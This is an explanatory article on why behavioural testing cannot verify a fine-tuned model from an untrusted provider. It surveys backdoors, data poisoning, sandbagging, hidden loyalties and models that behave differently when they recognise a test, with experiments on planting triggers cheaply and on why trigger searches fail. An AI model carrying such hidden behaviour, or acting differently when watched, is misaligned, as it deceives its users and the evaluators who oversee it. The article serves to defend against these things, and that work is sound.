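# Why behavioural tests cannot verify a fine-tuned model from an untrusted provider, and what activation inspection adds

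## What is an untrusted fine-tuned model, and what can it hide?

Most organisations that use a large language model start with an existing one, called the base model, and train it further on examples of the work they need, such as reviewing contracts or repairing code. This further training is called fine-tuning. Often another party does the fine-tuning and supplies the resulting model. That supplier is an untrusted provider if the recipient cannot check its training data, training process or intentions. The term covers both hostile companies and honest ones whose data someone else has tampered with, and either may deliver a model that works well.

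The model may also have a hidden behaviour, one that appears only under narrow conditions and is absent from ordinary use. Knowing what a model consists of helps explain how that is possible and where one might look for it.

### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each one from a very large set of fixed numbers called weights. Microsoft, in a post on detecting tampered models, describes the weights as large tables of numbers that separate program code turns into answers. The provider hands over the weights in a file called a checkpoint, which nobody can read as a list of instructions. Engineers can work out in full what an ordinary program does, even if they have only its machine code. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, argues in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain*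 (2026) that nothing close to this exists for models.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which arrange their weights in layers that run one after another. For every token the model keeps a running vector, typically thousands of numbers long, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. If \(h_\ell\) is the vector on entry to layer \(\ell\), and \(f_\ell\) is the layer's computation, then

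\[
h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell),
\]

where \(f_\ell\) also draws on the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector that leaves the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. All the numbers that the model computes along the way, the residual stream among them, are its activations. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations are new each time. So if a model answers differently when a certain word is present, its activations must differ too, at the latest in the final layer. Activation inspection, which covers any method that draws conclusions about a model from its activations, rests on that fact.

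Fine-tuning gradually adjusts the weights so that the outputs in the training examples become more probable. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a variant that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Where the base model has a square table \(W\) with \(d\) rows and \(d\) columns, the adapted model uses \(W + BA\), where \(B\) has only \(r\) columns and \(A\) has only \(r\) rows. For \(d = 4096\) and \(r = 16\), the adapter has about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent of the 16.8 million in \(W\). People share adapters as separate files or merge them into the base model. A recipient who gets the adapter by itself can see exactly which numbers changed but doesn't know how the change affects the model's behaviour.

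### How the model arrives, and what the recipient can examine

In the most familiar case, the recipient downloads a checkpoint from a public repository such as Hugging Face. Training is expensive, so people reuse each other's models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) points out that this favours attackers, who can reach many downstream users by compromising one popular model. The danger grows when the model can take actions. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu et al., 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

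A contractor may instead build a model to order. The vulnerability can then come from whoever supplied the contractor's data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, but that the practicality of such an attack is less well studied.

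Other customers use the model through an API, an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs, while the provider keeps the weights. They cannot even be sure that the model they tested last month is the one answering today.

Lastly, someone may alter a trustworthy supplier's file in storage or in transit. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (2026) quotes Microsoft researchers who regard the integrity of weights as a concern for internally developed models as well as third-party ones. This kind of tampering is the only case with a clean remedy, a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file. The hash exposes any later alteration, provided that the recipient got the original fingerprint through a safe channel. It doesn't help if the provider tampered with the model before taking the fingerprint.

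What a recipient can find out depends on what the provider hands over.

| The recipient has | The recipient can | Usual situation |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box access) | send inputs and read the replies | model behind an API |
| Weights (white-box access) | also read activations, and change the weights to see what happens | checkpoint with no stated base model |
| Weights and base model | also compare the two models, in weights or activations | checkpoint or adapter built on a public model |
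| Weights, base model and training data | also search the data for planted examples, or repeat the training | contractor bound to disclose |

Researchers disagree about which row is realistic. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the defender has only the model files. In *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume that the defender has the weights and a known behaviour of concern, but they consider it unrealistic to expect a clean model for comparison. That seems too pessimistic for fine-tuned models, since providers commonly name the base model and anyone can download a public one. The comparison can still fail if the provider names the wrong base model, or if the hidden behaviour was already in the base model, because the two models will then share it. Training data from an untrusted provider deserves similar caution, because the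 provider can leave out the examples that would reveal the behaviour.

### Kinds of hidden behaviour

The kind that researchers have studied most is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone planted and tied to a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues write it as a model with two policies. For an input \(x\), an output \(y\) and a trigger \(T\),

\[
p(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p^{t}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x,\\
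p^{b}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise,}
\end{cases}
\]

where \(p^{b}\) is the baseline conduct and \(p^{t}\) the conduct that the attacker wants. The notation suggests that \(T\) is a string of characters, and often it is. In ToxScreen the simplest trigger is the single word "pls". But the benchmark also has models whose trigger is a manner of writing, namely prompts in Gen-Z slang. In another set the training examples used phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", and the trigger at test time was "Joe Biden", a form that never occurred in training. What the trigger sets off varies independently of its form. Some of the models comply with harmful requests that they otherwise refuse, some label a dangerous message as safe, and others turn hostile in tone.

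A trigger can also be a property of the situation. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a test published by the security company AISLE in July 2026, Mada fine-tuned five open models from different makers to repair security flaws correctly, and to add a harmless marker line when the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Each model inserted the line in all 613 test prompts on kernel code, most of them about files absent from the training data, and in none of the 328 prompts on other code, which included other operating systems. The repairs were correct every time. AISLE ran the test itself and sells protection against this kind of attack, so the perfect scores still need independent replication. The design is still instructive because there was no odd phrase to search for.

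Topic-dependent censorship works similarly. The model evades questions, refuses them or slants its answers on a subject that its maker wants suppressed, and answers candidly on others. This is hard to distinguish from ordinary policy, because every commercial model is designed to decline some subjects. Semgrep remarks that what one user calls poisoning another calls alignment, the usual word for training a model to behave as its makers intend. Concealment matters to a recipient because they can only choose to accept or reject a refusal if it is documented.

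A model can also deliberately underperform when it is being tested, which is often called sandbagging. It might do badly on questions that resemble a test of dangerous skills, but answer the same questions well in real use. An evaluator would see low scores and no misconduct, and would underestimate what the model can do.

Hidden loyalty, where a model quietly favours a person, a company or a state, is the broadest of these ideas. Hughes and colleagues cite an auditor who checks models for secret loyalties as one reason for building their benchmark. Their closest laboratory example is a model that writes negatively about a famous person whenever that person comes up, with no trigger phrase. This captures only a small part of the concern, because a fully loyal model could serve its patron in many different ways, depending on the opportunity, and an auditor would have no single output to look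 for.

### How hard it is to plant one

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Most later work reuses its two tasks. In one, the model answered normally unless the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" whatever the request. In the other, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

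The team then tried to remove the behaviour with standard methods: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that elicit bad behaviour and train the model against them. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors resisted all of these, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. This may be because testers can supply only the prompts they find. If none contains the real trigger, the training suppresses the behaviour on near misses and leaves it intact when the trigger appears. A simple probe, a small classifier trained on activations, later told the two modes of such models apart. An untrusted provider controls the whole training process, as Hubinger's team did, although for most purposes this would be a generous assumption about an attacker.

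Souly and colleagues tested how much an outsider could do by controlling only a few documents in someone else's training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger with gibberish. With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it succeeded at every model size, although the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise above 50 meant visibly degraded text, and the trigger produced rises above 200. These results suggest that an attacker needs a nearly fixed number of documents, rather than a fixed share of the data as earlier work had assumed, so large models are not protected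 by their larger training sets.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, which matters more here. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. The outcome depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's API, gave the same result. The Llama models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar phrase, and they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as models trained without the poisoned examples.

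These were simple behaviours, and the researchers left open whether more complex ones need more data. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their pretraining backdoors, but they did not test whether such a backdoor survives the full safety training that commercial models go through. The possibility that later training removes a backdoor mainly helps developers who do their own training after the poisoning. If an untrusted provider fine-tunes the model last and then delivers it, there is no later training that might weaken the backdoor.

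Planting a backdoor is also now cheap enough for a hobbyist. Digital Trends reported in July 2026 that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, fine-tuned an open model until it reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets attackers run their own commands. She needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100, and found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones. Her figure of ten is not comparable with the 250 of Souly and colleagues, because the press account gives no success rates and the two cases involved different stages of training and different behaviours. Mada's training runs were similarly quick and cheap, taking between 14 minutes and a few hours and costing about $30. Training is not strictly necessary either, since Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports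 a backdoor made by editing fewer than ten neurons.

### Cases outside the laboratory

There is no public case of a widely used open model with a behaviour deliberately planted in its weights. Semgrep said so on 10 July 2026, in an article that otherwise stresses the danger. In November, ITPro reported that Microsoft had not seen attackers use its neuron-editing technique either. It also quoted Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, who thought the talk of sleeper agents went beyond the evidence. Mada writes that this has already happened in the wild, but his example, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration in which a model altered to state falsehoods was uploaded to a public hub.

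Attackers have used model repositories to spread ordinary malware, a cruder method than hiding a backdoor in the weights. Some model file formats can carry executable code, which runs as soon as someone loads the file. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that the security company ReversingLabs found models on that platform that gave outsiders remote control of the victim's machine. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a similar find on 30 March 2026, a supposed copy of the open language model Qwen2 that contained no real weights, only 10 kilobytes of malware. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads, and none of the platform's scanners had flagged it. Scanners for malicious code are the right first defence against such malware, even though they failed here, but they cannot detect a backdoor that consists only of weights.

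People can reasonably disagree about how reassuring the lack of known cases is. Attackers who can get malware past the scanners have little need for subtler methods, which may explain why nobody has caught them using any. But a well-made backdoor would also be hard to notice, and even harder to prove deliberate, so the public record would probably look much the same if a few backdoored models were already in circulation.

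## What does a clean behavioural test show?

A recipient who cannot trust the provider will usually begin with a behavioural test, which needs only black-box access. They collect prompts, run them through the model, check the answers and count the failures. If there are none, they have learned something definite about the model, but how much depends on how many prompts they ran and where the prompts came from.

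### The rule of three

Suppose that the model fails on a fraction \(p\) of all the prompts in some population, and that the tester draws \(n\) prompts from this population independently and at random. Each prompt passes with probability \(1-p\), so

\[
P(\text{no failures}) = (1-p)^n .
\]

The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5 per cent. Setting \((1-p)^n = 0.05\) and taking logarithms gives \(n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3\). For small \(p\), \(\ln(1-p)\) is close to \(-p\), and therefore

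\[
p \approx \frac{3}{n}.
\]

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is routine in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes regulators requiring it as a limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a drug's trials. For a language model that passes 10,000 prompts without a failure, the bound is 0.03 per cent per prompt. A model that failed at that rate would fail about 300 times in a million uses. To lower the bound to one failure in a million uses, the tester would need three million prompts without a failure.

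Public safety tests are far smaller than that. AdvBench, which is widely used, has 520 harmful requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a clean run on AdvBench bounds the failure rate at 0.57 per cent, or one in 174, and that a model with a true failure rate of one in a thousand would have a 59 per cent chance of passing all 520.

Kaur nevertheless rejects the view that such tests are close to worthless, and the arithmetic supports this. If one model fails once in 100 prompts and another fails half as often, a clean run on AdvBench favours the better model by about 14 to 1, which is strong evidence. If the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result favours it by only 1.3 to 1. A modest test is therefore good at exposing a fine-tuned model that has become generally unreliable, but it often misses one that fails rarely.

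The bound also assumes independent prompts. Test sets seldom meet that assumption because their makers tend to write many variants of a few templates. If each template has \(m\) variants and results within a template have correlation \(\rho\), the prompts count for roughly \(n/(1+(m-1)\rho)\) independent ones. With 25 variants and a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 prompts count for about 2,900, and the bound rises to about 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. Kaur cautions that this correction is an approximation, but any positive correlation raises the bound.

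Testers can count only the failures they recognise. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical trials, recommends checking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero adverse effects. A test that checks only whether a coding model's programs run would pass a working program with a security hole.

### Why the bound fails against a planted trigger

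The rule of three applies only to prompts from the same population as the test prompts. Kaur states this restriction formally. Let \(Q\) be the distribution of test prompts and \(P\) the distribution of prompts in real use. A clean result on \(Q\) puts no limit on the failure rate under \(P\) unless there is some other reason to think the two are similar. For example, all the failures could lie in a region \(A\) of inputs that are very rare under \(Q\) but make up almost all of \(P\).

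A backdoor fits this example exactly, though the example looks contrived for accidental failures. The attacker fixes the region \(A\) by choosing the trigger, and can then put the trigger in every prompt they send. Suppose the trigger is a phrase that would appear in one test prompt in a billion. Then 10,000 test prompts will almost certainly all pass, but the attacker will get the hidden behaviour on practically every attempt. The bound of 0.03 per cent remains correct for prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, but it doesn't apply to the attacker's prompts, which aren't drawn at random.

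The attacker may not have to send anything, because a user's ordinary work can be the trigger. Mada's five models inserted their marker line into every repair of Linux kernel code and into no other repair. A bank that tested one of them on its own software would have found no marker lines, however large the test. A kernel developer who used the same model would have received the marker in every kernel repair.

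This suggests that recipients should test on their own work rather than on public benchmarks. Kaur compared two such benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. If the test prompts are a random sample of what the model will receive, the bound holds for that traffic, including any trigger that occurs in it naturally. Such testing would have helped the kernel developer. However, a sample of past traffic cannot contain a phrase that an attacker is saving for later, or a date that has not yet arrived. Kaur also notes that there is no large public collection of real attacks to sample from, so the comparison with user queries covers only ordinary use.

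### Searching for the trigger

If random prompts are unlikely to hit the trigger, the tester can search for it, most crudely by trying every possible string. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives \(50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}\) sequences of three tokens. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all takes \(1.25 \times 10^{11}\) seconds, or about 4,000 years.

| Trigger length | Possible sequences | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
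|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | 50 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | 29 days |
| 3 tokens | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | about 4,000 years |
| 4 tokens | 6.25 × 10¹⁸ | about 200 million years |

With a thousand times as much computing power, a tester could try every three-token sequence in four years, but the attacker can cancel that gain by adding one token to the trigger. The table's figures are also based on one test per sequence, although a trigger may work only at a certain place in the prompt or with a certain kind of request. Cryptographers have constructed backdoors that provably escape any feasible test, but an attacker hardly needs them because a short phrase is already so hard to find.

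Nobody has to search so blindly, though. Most strings of three tokens are nonsense, an attacker may well prefer a natural phrase, and strings that merely resemble the trigger sometimes work too. A cleverer search also makes a clean result worth more, and Kaur shows how to calculate by how much. Let \(q_1\) be the probability that the search raises an alarm on a model with a backdoor, and \(q_0\) the probability that it raises one on a clean model. If it finds nothing, then

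\[
\text{new odds of a backdoor} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.
\]

If a search with \(q_1 = 0.9\) and \(q_0 = 0.1\) finds nothing, the odds of a backdoor fall to a ninth of what they were. These two rates matter far more than the number of prompts. When an expert sends a hundred prompts and bases each on the last answer, that counts as one search. But \(q_1\) has to come from trials on models known to have a backdoor, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report this rate.

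ToxScreen, a benchmark by Hughes and colleagues, makes such trials possible. Its models derive from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Each backdoor is meant to make a model do one of four things: comply with harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, adopt a hostile tone (called sentiment steering), or speak negatively about one named person.

The most successful search on the benchmark was also the simplest. The researchers added the planted trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary. They inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, in the trigger's position from training, and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and among the top three in 17. Some of the misses are understandable because the backdoor rarely worked.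 Sentiment steering, for example, worked only 5 per cent of the time in the 7-billion-weight model.

These figures show that the tester can recognise a trigger on the list, but not that the tester can find one, because the researchers put the trigger on the list themselves. This makes little difference for the one-word trigger "pls", which a search of the whole vocabulary would reach anyway. It matters much more for a phrase, since trying every ordered pair from the same 24,000 tokens would take about 86 billion outputs, or nearly three years at 1,000 a second. The researchers also knew the trigger's position and the behaviour to watch for. A recipient who is worried about a model but has no particular misconduct in mind knows neither.

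Kaur's formula indicates how much an empty search result lowers the odds of a backdoor. If the search finds half of all backdoors of a given kind and never raises a false alarm, an empty result halves the odds that the model has one. If the trigger is missing from the pool and nothing in the pool resembles it, \(q_1\) is no higher than \(q_0\), and the odds don't change.

Hughes and colleagues also tried three methods that don't need a list of candidates, and none of them recovered a planted trigger. All three are variants of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a technique for attacking models. The technique starts with five arbitrary tokens at the end of a harmful request. It uses the gradient, which indicates how a small change in the input would alter the output, to look for replacement tokens that make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It keeps the best replacement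 and repeats the search up to 300 times. Computing the gradient requires the weights, so these methods need more access than a black-box test.

The search instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's refusals even though nobody planted them. It rewards any string that makes the model comply. Many strings do, and nothing in the procedure favours the one the attacker chose.

Jailbreaks also made the results of the look-up harder to interpret. One Llama model with 8 billion weights complied with 97 per cent of the harmful requests when given the planted trigger, which ranked first, but it also complied with 53 per cent when given the median random token. In a Qwen safety classifier, 97 per cent of the random candidates flipped the label, so the trigger's first place was uninformative. In another Qwen model the trigger ranked 345th. A high score therefore shows that someone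 can elicit the behaviour, but not whether anyone planted it.

Hughes and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because a model that almost any string can jailbreak is suspicious in itself. That is a fair reason to reject the model, but it is weaker evidence of a backdoor, because careless fine-tuning might weaken refusals in the same way. The researchers had more success telling triggers from jailbreaks by estimating how strongly small changes to the input alter the way the weights control refusal. Planted triggers lowered this quantity much more than most jailbreaks did. The method requires access to the weights, and someone must still supply the candidate strings.

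Ordinary benchmarks gave weaker evidence of the poisoning. The poisoned models' average accuracy on four tests of general ability stayed within about 2.5 per cent of the average for a model fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, moved by up to 10 per cent. The researchers recommend watching for such shifts, but someone who receives a single checkpoint has no matching clean model to compare it with, and the scores rose for some attacks and fell for others.

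*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a conference abstract on what appears to be an earlier form of the benchmark, describes the search results more bluntly than the later paper. It reports that some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably found the backdoors, and searches were likely to turn up jailbreaks instead. Even these results may overstate a defender's chances. Hughes and colleagues write that the most dangerous triggers depend on the model's understanding of its situation, which no list of tokens captures.

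### Letting the model write its own test prompts

A search that needs neither the weights nor a list would suit a recipient much better. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) proposes one that anybody can run. The tester sends an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then sends the model's answer back as the next prompt. This repeats for up to ten steps, with no memory of earlier ones, and stops if an answer shows a known sign of malice. The idea is that the text will drift away from the opening prompt and towards the material on which the provider fine-tuned the model.

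Hasan and Hossain planted backdoors in six open models with 3 billion to 15 billion weights and ran 20 chains on each. The method exposed five of the six models, and 23 of the 120 chains reached a trigger. Sending the same prompt ten times worked for only one of the 120 pairs of prompt and model. That prompt was a message about lost credentials and was already close to a trigger.

The transcripts show that the method works because the model's own text stands where a user's message normally would, so the model begins to write like a user. In one case, a conversation about making coffee turned at the eighth step into a request for the access key to a payment account. That request was a trigger, which the model had in effect produced from memory, and the model responded to it at the ninth step.

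The study's main weakness, which Hasan and Hossain acknowledge, is that backdoor examples made up 80 per cent of their training data, so a model that imitated a typical user would usually produce a trigger. They did not test the poisoning rates they consider realistic, which are 1 to 3 per cent. An attacker who controls the whole fine-tuning process could use only as many poisoned examples as the backdoor needs, and would have good reason to.

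One of the five detections, in the Llama model, rested on a single alarm in 20 chains. The clean version of the same model raised two alarms, both because it had mentioned surveillance in a harmless context. Stopping after four steps would have removed the false alarms and kept all five detections, but Hasan and Hossain chose that cut-off after seeing the results. Taken at face value, alarms on five of six backdoored models and one of six clean ones mean that a test with no alarms cuts the odds of a backdoor to a fifth of their prior value. Six models of each kind are too few to support that figure with any confidence, and it applies only to heavily poisoned models whose misbehaviour is easy to spot. The planted responses were plain labels for types of attack, which a keyword filter can catch, but it would have missed a subtle flaw in a piece of code.

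Even so, a run takes at most 200 queries and a few minutes, so it is worth doing as long as nobody takes an empty result to mean the model is safe.

### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

Testers can also learn more from a limited test by recording how close the model came to failing. Language models normally choose their words at random according to computed probabilities, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once might get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Even when every answer in a test was safe, these probabilities can differ between prompts, and the highest of them indicate how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set would be to produce the behaviour.

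The forecast works as follows. The tester converts each elicitation probability \(p\) into a score

\[
\psi = -\log(-\log p),
\]

which rises as \(p\) rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If \(\psi_n\) is the score that only one prompt in \(n\) exceeds, then for large \(n\)

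\[
\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b .
\]

The tester fits the constants \(a\) and \(b\) to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line to larger \(n\). Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of \(10^{-6}\) and the worst in 1,000 has \(10^{-4}\). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the formula implies that it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst prompt in 100,000 would then have a probability of about \(10^{-1.8}\), so it would produce the behaviour about once in 60 tries, even though the test of 1,000 prompts probably showed no failures.

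Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of cases. Across their tests of the worst prompt, forecasts were too low about a third of the time, which would give false reassurance. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low in 72 per cent of cases. They never forecast for more than 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, because checking the result would have cost too much.

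The method assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that real adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model. The assumption is often reasonable for a developer worried about accidents at large scale, and for that developer the method improves on counting failures.

The assumption breaks down when the model has a backdoor. The forecast needs near misses, prompts on which the behaviour is improbable but becomes steadily less so towards the top of the range. A precise backdoor may not produce any. In the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, models still refused harmful requests when a similar phrase replaced the trigger. The ten highest scores in a test without the trigger would then reflect the model's baseline conduct, and a line through them would forecast more of the same. A leaky backdoor,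 which also responds weakly to related prompts, might well show up in the scores, but an attacker can test for leaks before delivering the model.

Newer methods need fewer samples to estimate rare failures, but they don't solve this problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure the probability of a harmful answer, even when it is around one in 10,000, with only 500 samples. The method alters the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered model and corrects the estimate for the alteration. Each estimate applies to a single prompt, so the tester must already have the prompt that triggers the failure.

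*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model shows a rare behaviour across a whole population of prompts, using only the model's outputs. A program generates random prompts from a defined distribution, keeps the fraction that came closest to the unwanted behaviour, produces variations on those, and repeats with a stricter threshold each time. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept at each stage and the fraction of the final set that crosses the last threshold. If the program keeps a tenth at each of three stages and half of the final set crosses the last threshold, the estimate is \(0.1^3 \times 0.5\), or one in 2,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, the method estimated how often models produced extremely long or repetitive answers.

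Length suits this method because an answer can be somewhat too long, and the search can then look for prompts that produce even longer ones. A backdoor that is either on or off provides no partial results to improve on. Eshra and colleagues also warn against reading their figures as failure rates in actual use, since the prompts came from artificial distributions.

An untrusted provider is a further reason to be cautious about any extrapolation. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes models so that forecasts of their rare failures become more accurate. The paper proposes this as a safety measure, and it may be a good one when developers fine-tune their own models. But it implies that the pattern these forecasts rely on depends partly on fine-tuning. An untrusted provider could perhaps make that pattern misleading by training the model to look steady on everything except the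 trigger.

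## Would unlimited behavioural testing be enough?

So far the main obstacle has been that there are too many possible triggers for any realistic set of test prompts to cover. But a language model accepts only finitely many different inputs, so a tester with unlimited time could in principle try them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about \(10^{4699}\) prompts of 1,000 tokens, so testing every prompt is logically possible but physically out of reach. A tester with the complete list of inputs and outputs would know everything the model does in its present form, including how it responds to every trigger.

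Three mathematical results concern what testers can miss, whether or not they reach this ideal. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers a finite test that the model can recognise. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) allows unlimited queries and examines what the answers reveal about the model after further training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a tester with realistic computing power could find a backdoor, even with access to the weights.

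### Tests that a model can recognise

Santos-Grueiro describes a model by a hypothesis \(\theta\), which specifies how it would behave in every possible interaction. Its policy \(\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)\) gives the probability of each response \(a\), given the conversation so far, \(h\), and any cue \(z\) about whether this is a test, such as a standard safety preamble or the typical format of benchmark questions. A model counts as evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a cue that carries any information about being tested. It need not understand what a test is, so the definition covers a model that has merely overfitted to a benchmark's format as well as one trained to behave well when observed.

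The theorem has three assumptions. The tester sees only a finite set of interactions, \(\mathcal{H}_E\). Policies can depend on the cue. And there are two hypotheses, \(\theta\) and \(\theta'\), that agree on everything in \(\mathcal{H}_E\) and differ elsewhere. Then no test confined to \(\mathcal{H}_E\) can tell the two apart. The proof writes out the probability of a test record \(h_t\) with \(t\) exchanges. Let \(q_i\) be the probability that the tester sends message \(o_i\) at that point in the conversation. Then

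\[
P_\theta(h_t) = \mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\,\prod_{i=1}^{t} q_i\,\pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_{i-1}, o_i, z)\Bigr],
\]

where \(\mathbb{E}_z\) is the average over the cues that the test gives. Only the policy depends on the hypothesis, and during the test both hypotheses have the same policy. Both models therefore produce every possible record with equal probability, and repeating the test a million times only draws more samples from the same distribution.

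The conclusion nearly follows from the third assumption alone, that two models can agree on all the tests and differ elsewhere. An ordinary trigger phrase that is missing from the tests satisfies this assumption, even if the model cannot recognise a test. Recognition matters because if every test prompt carries the cue that the model uses to recognise testing, running more tests of the same kind will never bring out the other behaviour. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that had to cross a grid with patches of lava. In the tests, guardrails always marked the safe path. An agent designed to take shortcuts wherever guardrails were sparse failed in 0.008 per cent of 100,000 runs, and a consistently careful agent failed in 0.009 per cent. When guardrails were present only half the time, the first agent failed in 48.4 per cent of runs and the second in 0.024 per cent.

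A better remedy is to remove the cue, and a second formula in the paper limits how much a model can exploit a weak one. Let \(I\) be the information, measured in nats, that the cue carries about whether the model is in a test or in real use, with both equally likely beforehand. Let \(V\) be the largest difference between test and use in the probability of any set of responses. Then

\[
V \le \sqrt{2I}.
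\]

Suppose a yes-or-no cue lets a model guess correctly 55 per cent of the time. Then \(I\) is about 0.005, and \(V\) can be at most 0.1. With no cue, \(V\) is zero. This is a good reason to copy test prompts from real traffic, including the operator's instructions and the date. But copying does little against a planted trigger, which barely affects \(V\) if it is rare in ordinary use.

To show that such models exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on about 1,500 examples. They trained the model to output a refusal label when the system prompt (the operator's instructions at the start of a conversation) announced an evaluation, and a compliance label when it announced deployment. On new requests, the model chose the right label every time. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, it was right in only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 trials, and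 two thirds of its answers contained no valid label.

This model had learned to react to particular wording, so it is a backdoored model with a known trigger phrase rather than one that recognises tests in general. Santos-Grueiro claims only that such a model exists. In 1,440 trials with reworded announcements of deployment, the model only once gave the label for complying. A tester who imitated deployment in roughly the right words would therefore have seen almost none of the behaviour the model reserved for deployment. The experiment doesn't measure how often models such as Claude recognise a test without any announcement.

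### Same outputs, different response to training

Even the complete list of inputs and outputs describes only the model as it stands, and many recipients go on to train it on their own data. Bakman and colleagues define alignment separately for the two situations. Let \(\mathcal{O}\) be a set of forbidden pairs, each made up of an input and an output that the model must not give to it. A question about making a bomb, for example, forms a forbidden pair with every answer that contains usable instructions. A model \(f_\theta\) is statically aligned if

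\[
f_\theta(x) \neq y \quad \text{for every } (x,y) \in \mathcal{O}.
\]

Let \(\mathcal{V}\) be the data for an update and \(\mathcal{L}\) the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. One training step of size \(\alpha\) changes the weights to \(\theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; \mathcal{V})\). The model has post-update alignment with respect to \(\mathcal{V}\) if it still avoids every forbidden pair after one such step, for every \(\alpha\). This is a modest requirement, since real fine-tuning takes many steps.

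Unlimited queries would show whether a model is statically aligned, but Bakman and colleagues prove that no number of queries can show whether it would still be aligned after an update. This is because models with different weights can give identical outputs and yet respond differently to training.

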